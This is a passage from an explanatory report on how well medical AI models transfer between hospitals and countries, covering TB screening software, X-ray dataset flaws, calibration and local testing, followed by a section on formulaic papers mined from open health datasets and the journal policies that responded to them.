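These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere, which is often untrue. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, 2025) estimated each patient's probability of disease before their X-ray, using MIMIC-CXR, the Boston X-ray collection. The models did worse among patients already likely to have the disease. Those are often the patients a doctor most needs help with, and a good average score can hide this weakness.

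### From Oxford to Vietnam

*Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of a rich and a poorer country. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues trained a COVID-19 screening model on 114,957 visits to Oxford hospitals from before the pandemic and 701 visits by patients with confirmed infections. The model used vital signs and blood tests recorded when patients arrived. The records aren't open data, but the same study design could test a model from any source.

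They then tested the model on 72,223 patients in four groups of English hospitals and on 3,431 patients in two Vietnamese hospitals, one in Ho Chi Minh City and one in Hanoi. Vietnam is a lower-middle-income country. The best version, a small neural network, had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.82 in England. In Vietnam its AUC was barely above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. To improve on this, the team tried training a new model on Vietnamese patients alone. They also tried transfer learning, which starts from the Oxford model and adjusts it with local data.

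| Model | AUC in Ho Chi Minh City | AUC in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Trained only on the same hospital's patients | 0.664 | 0.662 |
| Oxford model adjusted in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| Oxford model adjusted in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |

In Ho Chi Minh City, where about 75% of the patients had COVID-19, the unchanged model had a sensitivity of 91% but a specificity of only 14%. These figures imply that 76% of the patients it flagged were infected, so a positive result barely changed the probability that a patient had COVID-19. Two-thirds of the patients it classified as negative were also infected. In Hanoi, the flagged patients were, if anything, slightly less likely to have COVID-19 than the average patient.

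Some of this may be due to differences between the patients rather than between a rich country and a poorer one. The English patients were admitted through emergency departments, and between 4% and 12% of them had COVID-19. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care at specialist hospitals for infectious diseases. As Yang and colleagues point out, telling COVID-19 from bacterial pneumonia is much harder than telling it from a broken leg, so the model might have failed in an English intensive care unit too. Even the models trained in Vietnam reached only 0.66, though they had data from few patients, at most about 730 in Ho Chi Minh City.

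The lowest haemoglobin value in the Vietnamese data was also implausible, at 11 grams per litre, which hardly anyone could survive. Someone may have entered a normal 11 grams per decilitre without converting it. A model can't detect such an error, and a hospital can fix it far more easily than it can retrain a neural network.

Thresholds were unreliable even within England. The team chose one meant to give 85% sensitivity, but actual sensitivity ranged from 69% in Bedfordshire to 84% in Portsmouth.

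### Tuberculosis software in Uganda and Mozambique

Software for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays has probably been tested in Africa more than any other medical AI. The results show how much one product's performance can vary between groups of patients. But because the products are commercial, we can't use their results to predict how well a student's model would do after training on the 800 open images from Shenzhen and Montgomery County.

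*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 52,835 people screened around Kampala with portable X-ray machines and qXR, a program from the Indian company Qure.ai that scores each image from 0 to 1. The program's AUC was 0.92, and at the maker's recommended threshold of 0.5, its estimated sensitivity was 79% and its specificity 95%. This is a very good result for software reading X-rays taken in tents near markets and bus stations.

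The estimate depends on an assumption about people who were not tested, and because the disease is so rare, a few dozen missed cases can change it substantially. Only people who scored at least 0.1 were asked for sputum, and 43,886 people scored lower. Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of this group, or about 44 people, had tuberculosis. If the true share was 0.3%, or about 132 people, the AUC falls to 0.83 and the sensitivity to 66%.

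Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised sensitivity to 90%, but it also raised the share of screened people who needed a sputum test from about 5% to 17%. A man under 40 who scored 0.47 had about the same chance of tuberculosis as a woman over 40 who scored 0.89. Setting separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%, with the same number of false alarms.

A newer version of the program did much worse in Maputo, the capital of Mozambique, which is also a low-income country. Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*, studied patients with advanced HIV. Doctors diagnosed tuberculosis in 116 of the 238 patients whose X-rays the program analyzed. At the 0.5 threshold, the program flagged 58 of those 116, a sensitivity of 50%, and its specificity was 92%. Of the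 patients whose X-rays it classified as normal, 30% had a tuberculosis diagnosis.

Doctors made most of these diagnoses without a positive laboratory test, so some of the patients the program didn't flag may not have had tuberculosis. But it also flagged only 13 of the 24 patients with laboratory confirmation (54%). A more likely explanation is that advanced HIV hid the disease on many of the X-rays. About 150 of the clinic's 487 new patients had tuberculosis, and the program flagged only 39% of them, partly because half of the 487 never got a reading.

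The two studies also illustrate how disease frequency affects the share of high-scoring patients who have tuberculosis. In Maputo, where half the patients had tuberculosis, 85% of those who scored at least 0.5 had the diagnosis. In Uganda, only 24% of those who scored at least 0.9 had a positive sputum test.

Mozambique's tuberculosis programme had adopted the software maker's threshold until it could set its own. In Zambia, researchers used local data to choose a threshold for a different program, InferRead DR Chest. Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating InferVision’s Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, took 1,890 X-rays from people in Lusaka, 37% of them HIV-positive, and picked the score at which sensitivity met the World Health Organization's target. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* (2026) reports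 sensitivities of 86–91% for leading programs in sub-Saharan Africa. A health ministry that used those figures to plan an HIV clinic would miss many patients.

There is also evidence that such software can improve care. Ciecierski-Holmes and colleagues describe a randomised trial of 1,462 adults with symptoms at a health centre in Malawi, in which patients started treatment sooner when the centre used X-ray software. Krones and Walker report that a model trained in Singapore to find diabetic eye disease remained accurate in Zambia.

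### When a few local patients are enough

The most encouraging result for open data comes from pregnancy scans. In *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2023) trained a model on an open Spanish dataset of 1,792 patients. It recognises which part of the fetus an image shows, such as the head or thigh bone, which helps less experienced staff take the right pictures.

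The Spanish model worked well in Denmark, with an AUC above 0.95, and in Algeria, where it reached 0.98. Both countries used ultrasound machines from the same manufacturer as most of the Spanish ones. Results were lower and less consistent in Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda. The researchers adjusted the last four layers of the network with local images. Images from four to six patients per country were enough to bring the AUC to its highest level, above 0.98 in every country. In Malawi, the adjusted Spanish model reached 0.992, compared with 0.933 for a model trained on local images alone.

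These figures are rough because each African hospital supplied only 25 patients, half of them for testing. The African images also lacked the "other" category, which covers the many non-standard views a midwife will see when moving the probe across the abdomen. Still, an open dataset saved these hospitals most of the work of building a model. The approach probably worked better here than for the COVID-19 model because the task hardly changes between countries, since a thigh bone looks much the same in Barcelona and Blantyre once the model has adjusted to the machine.

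Models trained on open heart sound recordings transferred far worse. Krones and Walker trained models to separate normal from abnormal recordings in two PhysioNet collections, one released for a 2016 competition and one from Brazil released for a 2022 competition.

| Trained on | Accuracy on the 2016 collection | Accuracy on the 2022 collection |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 collection | 85% | 52% |
| 2022 collection | 24% | 60% |

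The Brazilian model classified about 24% of the heart recordings in the 2016 collection correctly, while a program that always answered "normal" would have scored 79%. Both models classified almost every recording from the other collection as abnormal. This is a harsh comparison because the Brazilian recordings come mostly from children and the 2016 recordings mostly from adults, whose hearts sound different. The same method scored 99% without any tuning on a third collection of short, clean recordings, so testing on that collection alone would have made the problem seem solved.

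Large local datasets are another way to get good results. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray model from Thailand, an upper-middle-income country, trained on most of 874,858 images from one Bangkok hospital. Its AUC was 0.994 on other images from that hospital and 0.970 at 13 other hospitals across the country. The drop is small, but it means the model ranked a healthy patient above a sick one five times as often. The training images were all good-quality standard views, and none came from portable bedside machines. Half of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the software.

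Training a model on local data does not guarantee that it will work well, however. *Classifying abnormalities in chest radiographs from Vietnam using deep learning* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.668 for a model trained on Vietnamese X-rays, compared with 0.653 for an earlier system trained elsewhere. The two models were tested on different images, so even this small advantage may not be real. Sasu, Agbettor and colleagues (2026), in *Can artificial intelligence bridge critical gaps in hypertension prediction and risk assessment*, describe a Nigerian model with 97% accuracy on data from 800 people and warn that it may be overfitted, meaning it learned quirks of those people.

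### Faults inside the popular X-ray collections

Some models fail in other hospitals because they never learned to recognise the disease. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) examined four of the most used X-ray collections: ChestX-ray14 and the more restricted MIMIC-CXR, PadChest and Stanford's CheXpert.

Software extracted most of the labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from radiologists' reports, and it sometimes misreads negated findings. For one Boston patient, the radiologist wrote "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia," but the software labelled the X-ray as pneumonia. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample of labels from both datasets disagreed with many of them.

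Wrong labels distort test results as well as training. If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model appears to be 90% accurate, and a model that has learned to copy the labelling software's mistakes can score higher. Newer labelling programs make fewer errors, and Google has made better labels for ChestX-ray14, but neither helps researchers who still test on the original labels.

Models also learn shortcuts, relying on things other than the disease itself, such as the letters that often mark the left or right side of an X-ray, or the tubes visible in intensive care patients. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so a model that learns to look for drains will find the patients whom doctors have already treated. That cue is missing at a rural clinic, where nobody has a drain yet. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model to guess which collection an image came from, and it was almost always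 right, so the images evidently carry marks of their origin unrelated to disease.

They then trained seven kinds of neural network on each collection and tested them on all four. These are the AUCs for one of them, DenseNet161:

| Trained on | ChestX-ray14 | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.921 | 0.652 | 0.516 | 0.723 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.478 | 0.879 | 0.501 | 0.490 |
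| CheXpert | 0.550 | 0.561 | 0.848 | 0.766 |
| PadChest | 0.814 | 0.578 | 0.646 | 0.944 |

All four collections come from high-income countries, and a model can fail badly even when it moves from one of them to another. The thresholds for flagging a patient transferred especially badly. One network trained on ChestX-ray14 flagged almost every patient in MIMIC-CXR, with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 0.1%.

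These results may be too pessimistic. The Boston model did no better than guessing at detecting enlarged hearts in Stanford's images, which is surprising because an enlarged heart looks much the same in both places and the same software labelled both collections. Scores also varied widely with the choice of network. Of two closely related networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest, one scored 0.860 and the other 0.485. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network only once per collection, with the same random starting point, so chance could explain some of the worst figures. Their broader finding, that scores fall sharply when a network is tested on a different collection, matches what others have found.

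Leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into the training data, raises a model's score at the hospital that supplied the data. ChestX-ray14 has between three and four images per patient on average. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of the images to training, a test image from a patient with four images has a 99% chance of having at least one of the other three in the training data. Rafferty and Rajan avoided this by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set, and PTB-XL's recommended split also keeps each patient's records together.

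The 2016 heart sound collection identifies the patient for only 490 of its 3,153 recordings, so Krones and Walker had to treat each recording as a different person. Recordings from one patient could therefore appear in both the training and test data, which probably inflated their 85% accuracy on that collection and exaggerated the fall to 52% on other data.

Reusing a test set for years can also make models look better than they are. Suppose 1,000 teams each build a model with a true sensitivity of 80% and test it on the 547 or so heart attacks in PTB-XL's recommended test set. By luck alone, the best of them would score between 85% and 86%, and that team would be the most likely to publish. The effect is smaller in practice because real models tend to make the same mistakes, but it grows when teams adjust their models after seeing the test results. Competitions avoid this by keeping a test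 set hidden. An earlier version of Krones and Walker's model scored 78.0% on data they had held back themselves and 77.1% on PhysioNet's hidden set, so their own estimate was only slightly too high.

### Ten studies from one children's hospital

Researchers with access to detailed hospital records don't necessarily test their models better. The Pediatric Intensive Care database (PIC) covers about 12,900 children treated at a large Chinese hospital between 2010 and 2018. As with MIMIC, users need training and a signed agreement. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (Ganatra, Shamim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies that used PIC to predict deaths, sepsis, blood clots and organ failure.

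None of the ten studies trained a model on earlier years and tested it on later ones, although hospitals change their treatments and record-keeping over time. None reported results by age group or sex, which matters when the patients range from newborns to teenagers. Only three checked whether the predicted risks matched what happened. In one study of 543 children, the AUC was about 0.19 lower on the test data than on the training data, a strong sign of overfitting. Several studies also used data from the same children, so their results don't independently confirm one another.

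Researchers aren't entirely to blame for not testing their models across time periods. PIC shifts each child's dates, as MIMIC-IV does, and Ganatra and colleagues acknowledge that users can't tell whether an admission came before or after a given year. Researchers with only the public files may therefore be unable to run the test the review recommends. PIC's owners could fix this by adding an approximate time period, as in MIMIC-IV. No similar obstacle prevents researchers from reporting results by age and sex.

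Only one of the ten studies tested its model on patients from another hospital. It transferred sepsis models between PIC and MIMIC after adjusting the measurements for age. A model trained on American adults was 77% accurate on Chinese children without retraining and 95% accurate with it. Ganatra and colleagues call this the strongest evidence in their review, but the study reported neither an AUC nor calibration. Figures from another of the ten studies imply that about 5% of the children had sepsis. If the share was similar in the transfer study, a program that never predicted sepsis would also have been about 95% accurate.

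### When the ranking is right but the risks are wrong

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk of death, about ten of them will die. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, which matters when a hospital reserves its last intensive care beds for patients above a certain risk.

*Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* (2024) tested COVID-19 models on patients in low- and middle-income countries. One model had a reasonable AUC of 0.76 but a calibration slope of 0.55, where 1 is ideal. A slope this low means the predictions are too extreme. If the model is right on average, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 77%, and a predicted 10% to about 23%. Doctors relying on these predictions would be too quick to give up on high-risk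 patients and to send low-risk patients home. Another model ranked patients better, with an AUC of 0.84, but underestimated their risks. Every model's performance varied between countries.

Recalibration takes much less work than retraining. It corrects the slope and the average risk with two numbers estimated from local patients, but it doesn't change how the model ranks patients. Recalibration therefore can't fix a model like the Oxford one in Hanoi, which couldn't rank the patients.

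### The least a hospital should test

A hospital can check a model on its own patients without sending their records anywhere. Before it lets the results influence care, it should do at least the following:

1. Fix the software version, the threshold and the kind of patient in advance. A result for one version may not hold for the next.
2. Include every eligible patient in order of arrival, on the machines the staff will really use. Blurred images and failed readings count too. At a health centre in Maputo, 10% of X-rays produced no valid reading.
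3. Establish who is sick without looking at the model's answer. *Accuracy of computer-aided detection of chest x-rays for pulmonary tuberculosis* (2026), a study in Uganda and South Africa, repeated the laboratory tests of patients with unclear results for up to three months.
4. Continue until the test includes at least 100 sick and 100 healthy people. A sensitivity of 80% then has a margin of error of about 8 points. Comparing groups of patients takes more.
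5. If the threshold needs changing, choose the new one on half of the patients and check it on the other half, with 100 sick people in each.
6. Compare the model with what staff do now, such as asking about a cough.

How long it takes to find 100 cases depends on how common the disease is. In the Zambian study, 15% of people had tuberculosis, so a similar clinic would need about 650 patients. A mass screening programme like Uganda's, where fewer than 1% of people are sick, would need more than 10,000. Such a programme could start with patients who have symptoms, but the result may not hold for people without symptoms.

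The hospital should also decide beforehand what result would be good enough. For a sensitive tuberculosis screening test, the World Health Organization's minimum is 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity. To be reasonably sure of reaching 90% sensitivity, a program would have to find at least 96 of the 100 sick people. By that standard, qXR did not quite pass in Uganda even at the lower threshold, where the interval for its sensitivity ran from 86% to 93%.

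A clinic with no radiologist might still reasonably use a program that falls short on the test if nobody would otherwise read its X-rays. It would then have to disregard normal readings for patients like those in Maputo. It should also repeat a smaller version of the test every year, and whenever it buys a new X-ray machine or the company updates the software.

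## Mass-produced papers from open data and the journals' response

In September 2025, two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, tightened their rules for papers based on open health data. Researchers had been using such data to produce thousands of formulaic papers, some of which almost certainly report links that don't exist. The new rules also make publishing harder for a student in Lilongwe who trains a model on open data and tests it carefully.

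### How one survey becomes hundreds of papers

NHANES, the American health survey, is easy to misuse partly because the agency that runs it documents it so well. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) lists five free software packages that fetch NHANES tables and prepare them for analysis. The latest survey has more than 700 variables. A team picks one as a predictor, such as vitamin D in the blood, and one illness, such as depression, then chooses an age group and a range of years. It runs a standard regression that adjusts for factors such as age, sex and smoking. This gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if the predictor and the illness were unrelated. If the p-value is below 0.05, a language model can write a paper around the result. For the next paper,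 the team changes one variable and keeps the rest, including much of the text.

*Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (Mainous, 2025) describes a faster version, in which a group correlates a whole matrix of variables and keeps whatever is statistically significant. This suits paper mills, which sell manuscripts to people who need publications, because they don't have to fake anything and data from a respected survey gives the paper instant credibility.

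The trouble is the number of tests. Suppose a team tests 100 associations, none of which is real. Each has a 5% chance of looking significant, so the team should expect

100 × 0.05 = 5 false discoveries

If a team runs 100 independent tests at the 5% significance level and none of the associations is real, it should expect about five false positives. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If the team publishes only those five results, each in its own paper, each paper appears to report a single idea that was tested and confirmed. The papers that Suchak and colleagues reviewed used 169 predictors and 138 health conditions, which make 23,322 possible pairs. If no pair were related, about 1,170 would still pass the test.

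Being able to choose which years to analyze gives a team more chances to find a false link. NHANES completed ten two-year surveys between 1999 and 2018, from which a team can choose 55 unbroken runs of years. A team that tries them all will find a false link far more than 5% of the time, even though the runs overlap and so don't amount to 55 separate tests.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.05% for 100 tests. Readers of a single paper can't do this because they don't know how many other associations the team tried. The correction also doesn't rule out associations that are real but misleading. For example, depressed people may spend less time outdoors and so make less vitamin D. A survey that measures depression and vitamin D at the same time can't show which came first, and with thousands of participants the p-value may be small enough to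 pass the corrected limit.

### What happened to NHANES

Suchak and colleagues searched two indexes of journal articles for papers published between January 2014 and October 9, 2024. Titles had to contain "NHANES", a form of "correlation" or "association", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two researchers screened the results, and a third settled disagreements. They kept only papers that linked a single predictor to a health condition, which left 341 papers in 147 journals. Springer Nature, including its BioMed Central journals, published about 31% of the papers, and Frontiers published 22%.

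An average of four such papers a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to October 9. AI tools probably explain part of this growth, but not its start, because the number had already risen eightfold in 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year.

Many teams also repeated one another. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (2025) found 411 NHANES papers that shared their predictor and outcome with at least one other paper. Twelve appeared in 2022 and 198 in 2024. Three of the predictor-outcome pairs had six papers each. Still, the 198 papers were less than 4% of the 5,182 NHANES papers the study counted for 2024, so most work on the survey was not redundant in this strict sense.

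To look for selective use of data, Suchak and colleagues examined 14 papers about one inflammation score calculated from blood cell counts. Only four used all the years available. Two linked the score to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although NHANES had data from 1999 to 2020. Suchak and colleagues counted leaving out years as selective only if the paper didn't justify it, since a team can have a good reason, such as a change of laboratory method.

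They then asked how many findings would survive if one team had made them all. Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a different significant link or a new version of an old one. They applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in place k, that satisfies

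p ≤ 0.05 × k / (28 × 3.93)

where 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28. That result and all those ranked above it survive. In 13th place was a link with inflammatory bowel disease, whose p-value of 0.002 was below the limit of 0.0059. The next two, at 0.008, were just above theirs. So 13 of the 28 findings survived, including links with dental health and cadmium in the blood, and 15 did not, including the one with vitamin D.

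The count of 13 surviving associations depends heavily on the correction method. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction omits the factor of 3.93, and all 28 associations would have passed it because their largest p-value was 0.044. But researchers probably ran far more than 28 tests, since teams rarely publish null results. If they had tested 280 associations to get these 28, Benjamini–Hochberg would also leave only 13.

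### Which other datasets were affected

In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) looked for similar surges in papers mentioning 36 health and biomedical datasets. For each dataset, they fitted an ARIMA forecasting model to the yearly number of papers from 2014 to 2022. The model predicts each year's change from the previous year's change and from its own last error. They flagged a dataset if its 2025 count was above the forecast's 95% confidence interval. They left out five datasets, four because they had too few papers and one because it opened too recently.

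Nine of the remaining 31 were above the interval. Together, these nine had 7,655 papers in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025. The 2025 total was 11,577 more than forecast from the earlier trend, an excess of about half of that year's papers.

| Dataset | Contents | Access | Papers in 2025 relative to 2022 | Largest growth by country of last author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US deaths and other health statistics | Open | 17.4× | Pakistan, 1 to 553 |
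| TriNetX | Hospital patient records | Institutional licence | 8.0× | United States, 205 to 1,309 |
| FAERS | Reports of suspected drug side effects | Open | 5.6× | China, 102 to 843 |
| FinnGen | Finnish genetic and health data | Genetic summaries open, the rest on application | 5.5× | China, 76 to 569 |
| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death | Open | 3.2× | China, 427 to 2,389 |
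| CHARLS | Survey of older people in China | Application | 2.9× | China, 442 to 1,208 |
| NHANES | US health survey | Open | 2.4× | China, 856 to 4,043 |
| UK Biobank | British volunteers | Genetic summaries open, the rest on application | 2.3× | China, 463 to 1,596 |
| MIMIC | Boston hospital records | Credentialed | 2.3× | China, 381 to 1,017 |

The number of papers on the Demographic and Health Surveys, the main household surveys in low-income countries, grew by only a tenth. The number on the American cancer registry SEER grew by the same proportion, and the number on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of tumour genetic data, fell by a fifth.

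The excess is not a count of bad papers, because the forecast is fitted to only nine yearly figures and some of the growth has legitimate causes. For example, researchers had a new version of MIMIC, and UK Biobank kept adding data. Spick and colleagues also can't tell whether the papers came from a paper mill or from many individuals using the same AI tools.

The papers' wording is stronger evidence of mass production. The word "trends" appeared in 20% of the titles of CDC WONDER papers in 2022 and in 69% in 2025. In the comparison group, papers on genomics, no word's share changed by more than 2.5 percentage points. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues read 40 randomly chosen CDC WONDER papers for *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*. All 40 used the same statistical method and software, divided the data in the same way and had practically the same paragraph on limitations,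 although their author lists were completely different.

Such papers can hurt patients as well as waste reviewers' time. FAERS collects voluntary reports, so it can't show how often a side effect occurs. News coverage of a drug may also prompt more reports. A paper that treats the reports as a measure of risk could frighten people into avoiding a useful medicine.

### Differences between countries

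China's share of papers on the nine datasets rose from 27% in 2022 to 45% in 2025, as its output grew by 8,679 papers. The United States added 2,408, nearly half of them on TriNetX, followed by Pakistan with 708, the United Kingdom with 383 and India with 264. China's share rose even more sharply among the NHANES papers that Suchak and colleagues selected. Two of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 had a main author based in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 to 2024. Their search included only papers with a particular form of title, so these figures don't describe NHANES research as a whole.

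Maupin and colleagues report that the share of papers using CDC WONDER data with at least one author in Pakistan rose from 0.5% in 2021 to 27.2% in 2025. These are probably shares of authors instead, because 0.5% of the 88 papers in 2021 is less than one paper. Maupin and colleagues suspect that junior doctors wanted publications, often with a British or American co-author, to support applications for visas and hospital training posts.

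Career rules that reward publishing many papers can explain such national patterns, but one cannot tell from the totals whether a particular author in Karachi or Wuhan did honest work. Maupin and colleagues warn that some of the papers may come from well-intentioned collaborations.

None of the five countries with the largest increases is low-income, although China, Pakistan and India are middle-income. Researchers in low-income countries such as Malawi and Chad now face stricter rules because of a surge in papers that came almost entirely from other countries.

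### What journals and the survey agency now ask

PLOS says in its policy statement that its editors check papers using public health and social science databases against "common standards around the research question and the age of the dataset". The statement doesn't give a maximum age or define an acceptable question. As before, researchers submitting observational studies should also include a STROBE checklist, which shows where the paper reports each standard element of its methods and results.

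Frontiers in Epidemiology requires manuscripts that consist mainly of computational studies of public data to "include appropriate validation", according to the journal's page. The page refers authors to a separate methodology policy for details, and the journal will not consider manuscripts that don't meet these standards.

The effect was much harsher than this wording suggests. The BMJ reported in 2025 that journals were rejecting such papers automatically. According to Institut Pasteur's *Les éditeurs sévissent face aux réutilisations inappropriées de bases de données publiques* (2025), the two publishers' changes caused the great majority of papers using these databases to be rejected automatically. In New York University's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*, Rumi Chunara, a researcher there who sometimes works with public data, calls the policies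 reasonable and expects them to lead to better science.

The Journal of Global Health chose a milder approach in July 2025. Authors can still submit papers that use large public databases, but Rudan, Song and colleagues (2025) set out a checklist for such papers in *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*. One of their concerns is whether an extract from the Global Burden of Disease study counts as original work when the same numbers are already in the study's long appendices. Chunara says such checklists take a lot of time but "make for good-quality work".

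The National Center for Health Statistics, which runs NHANES, has kept its data open. In guidance published on January 26, 2026, NCHS (2026) points out that a 2018 law requires federal agencies to make data public by default, and says that responsibility for the quality of a paper lies with its authors and publishers. The guidance sets no binding conditions. It tells editors and reviewers what to look for:

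- whether the authors used the survey weights and said which ones
- whether they allowed for NHANES visiting selected areas instead of choosing people at random from the whole country
- whether they counted the right people, since the survey asks some questions only of those who gave a certain earlier answer
- whether they adjusted for changes in laboratory equipment when comparing years

The second item alone could remove many findings. People in the same area tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of people from across the country. If this doubles the variance of a result, a p-value calculated as 0.02 without accounting for it should be about 0.10.

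### Would controlled access help?

Spick and colleagues want data holders to control access and require preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their question and planned analysis before they start. The two measures work best together because anyone can analyse an open file first and register the analysis afterwards, which a holder can prevent by releasing the data only after registration. Genetics reduced a similar flood of false findings through measures that included preregistration and a far stricter p-value threshold, usually 0.00000005. *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices* (Maupin, Spick and Geifman, 2025) also argues for safeguards, on the grounds that people can exploit free data like any other public good.

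But the 2026 figures give little reason to think that restricting access is enough. The table below sorts the 31 datasets by type of access, following Spick and colleagues except for eICU, the American intensive care database, which is counted as controlled because it requires credentials.

| Access | Datasets | Flagged for a surge |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 16 | 4 (25%) |
| Registration, application, credentials or licence | 12 | 3 (25%) |
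| Open summaries, controlled individual records | 3 | 2 |

These numbers are small, and Spick and colleagues chose the datasets from their own knowledge of the field. The open datasets probably also account for more of the excess papers. Still, MIMIC was flagged despite requiring credentials, and TriNetX despite requiring an institutional licence. Spick and colleagues write that eight of the nine flagged datasets have open elements, but by their own descriptions only six do, because MIMIC, CHARLS and TriNetX all restrict access. The July 2025 preprint of their study flagged only five datasets, all at least partly open, and three of the four they added later restrict access.

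How easy a dataset is to analyze may matter more than whether it is open. Most of the open datasets that saw no surge in papers hold data on genes, proteins or other molecules, which take specialist knowledge to interpret. The datasets flagged for a surge mostly record illnesses, drugs and deaths in columns that researchers can put into a regression without that knowledge.

Access controls that require an affiliation also exclude some people with good research questions while admitting some who just want a quick publication. A junior doctor at a large hospital has a supervisor to act as a referee and may have a TriNetX licence through the hospital, but a self-taught programmer in Malawi has neither.

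Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, an editorial in a PLOS journal, call open data a frontline defence against fraud. The NHANES study supports this view, because Suchak and colleagues needed no one's permission to compare the years of data each team used with the years available. Access also matters for authors' own accountability, since many journals make them sign that they "had full access to all the data in the study", as Retraction Watch's *The uncomfortable truth an explosion of papers reveals about authors’ access* (2026) explains in connection with TriNetX. Anyone who has downloaded the NHANES files they analysed can sign this honestly.

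### Researchers who have only open data

The new rules most affect researchers who depend on public data. If a journal rejects 90% of papers on public data, a group in London that uses such data for a fifth of its work loses 18% of its papers, while a researcher in Lilongwe with no other data loses 90%. According to the editorial behind the Journal of Global Health's checklist, open repositories particularly benefit early-career researchers, who may need a first publication to get a post or a grant.

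This unequal effect is inferred from who depends on open data. PLOS's statement and the accounts of the crackdown from Institut Pasteur and NYU don't include rejection rates, either by country or overall. Publishers could easily produce these figures because they record where authors work and which papers they reject.

A rule about the age of data could also do harm if editors apply it strictly. PTB-XL's heart recordings are thirty years old, which makes them unreliable for estimating how common a disease is today but hardly affects a comparison of two methods for reading an ECG.

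Journals can stop most formulaic papers with conditions that don't depend on an author's employer. They could ask authors to list earlier papers on the same predictor and outcome and explain what is new, which takes an afternoon with a free search engine. They could also require authors to report how many associations they tested and, as Suchak and colleagues recommend, to use all available years of data or justify leaving some out. Suchak and colleagues also suggest that data providers issue application numbers for authors to print in their papers. If individuals could register for these numbers, there would be a record of who planned which study without requiring a university's signature.

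Preregistration is also free. With open data, an author can make it credible by registering the analysis before the agency releases the survey, though the wait for the release may be too long for a student.

Frontiers' validation requirement is harder to meet without a laboratory or partner hospital, but a second open dataset can sometimes satisfy it. A student could train a model to recognise atrial fibrillation on the German recordings in PTB-XL and test it on Brazilian patients in CODE-15%. Before spending months on this, the student should ask the journal's editor whether it would count as "appropriate" validation.

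## Other routes to restricted data, and what they cost

Only Malawian records can show whether a model trained on open data works in Malawi, but hospitals there may have good reasons not to release them. Researchers can still run a model or program where the records are kept, work with an imitation of the data, or collect new data on terms the hospital sets.

| Route | What moves | Who must agree | Main cost | What can leak | With no institution? |
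|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Model updates, many times over | Every hospital | A capable computer and technical staff at each hospital | Traces of patients in the model | No |
| Sending a model for testing | A model goes in, a few scores come out | One hospital | Staff time to establish who is sick | Very little, unless groups are tiny | Yes, with one willing doctor |
| Secure environment | Code goes in, checked results come out | The data holder and usually an employer | Computing time and a steady connection | Whatever the checkers miss | Rarely |
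| Synthetic data | Invented records | The holder of the real records | Making and checking the records | Patients whom the generator copied | Yes, if published openly |
| New local dataset | Whatever the hospital's terms allow | Ethics committees, research council, hospital | Years of collecting and labelling | The same as from any patient file | Depends on the terms |

### Federated learning

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model while each keeps its own records. A server sends every hospital the same model. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns the changed parameters, which are the numbers inside the model. The server averages them, sends out the result and starts another round. The usual rule gives each hospital a weight equal to its number of patients:

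new value = (n₁ × w₁ + n₂ × w₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

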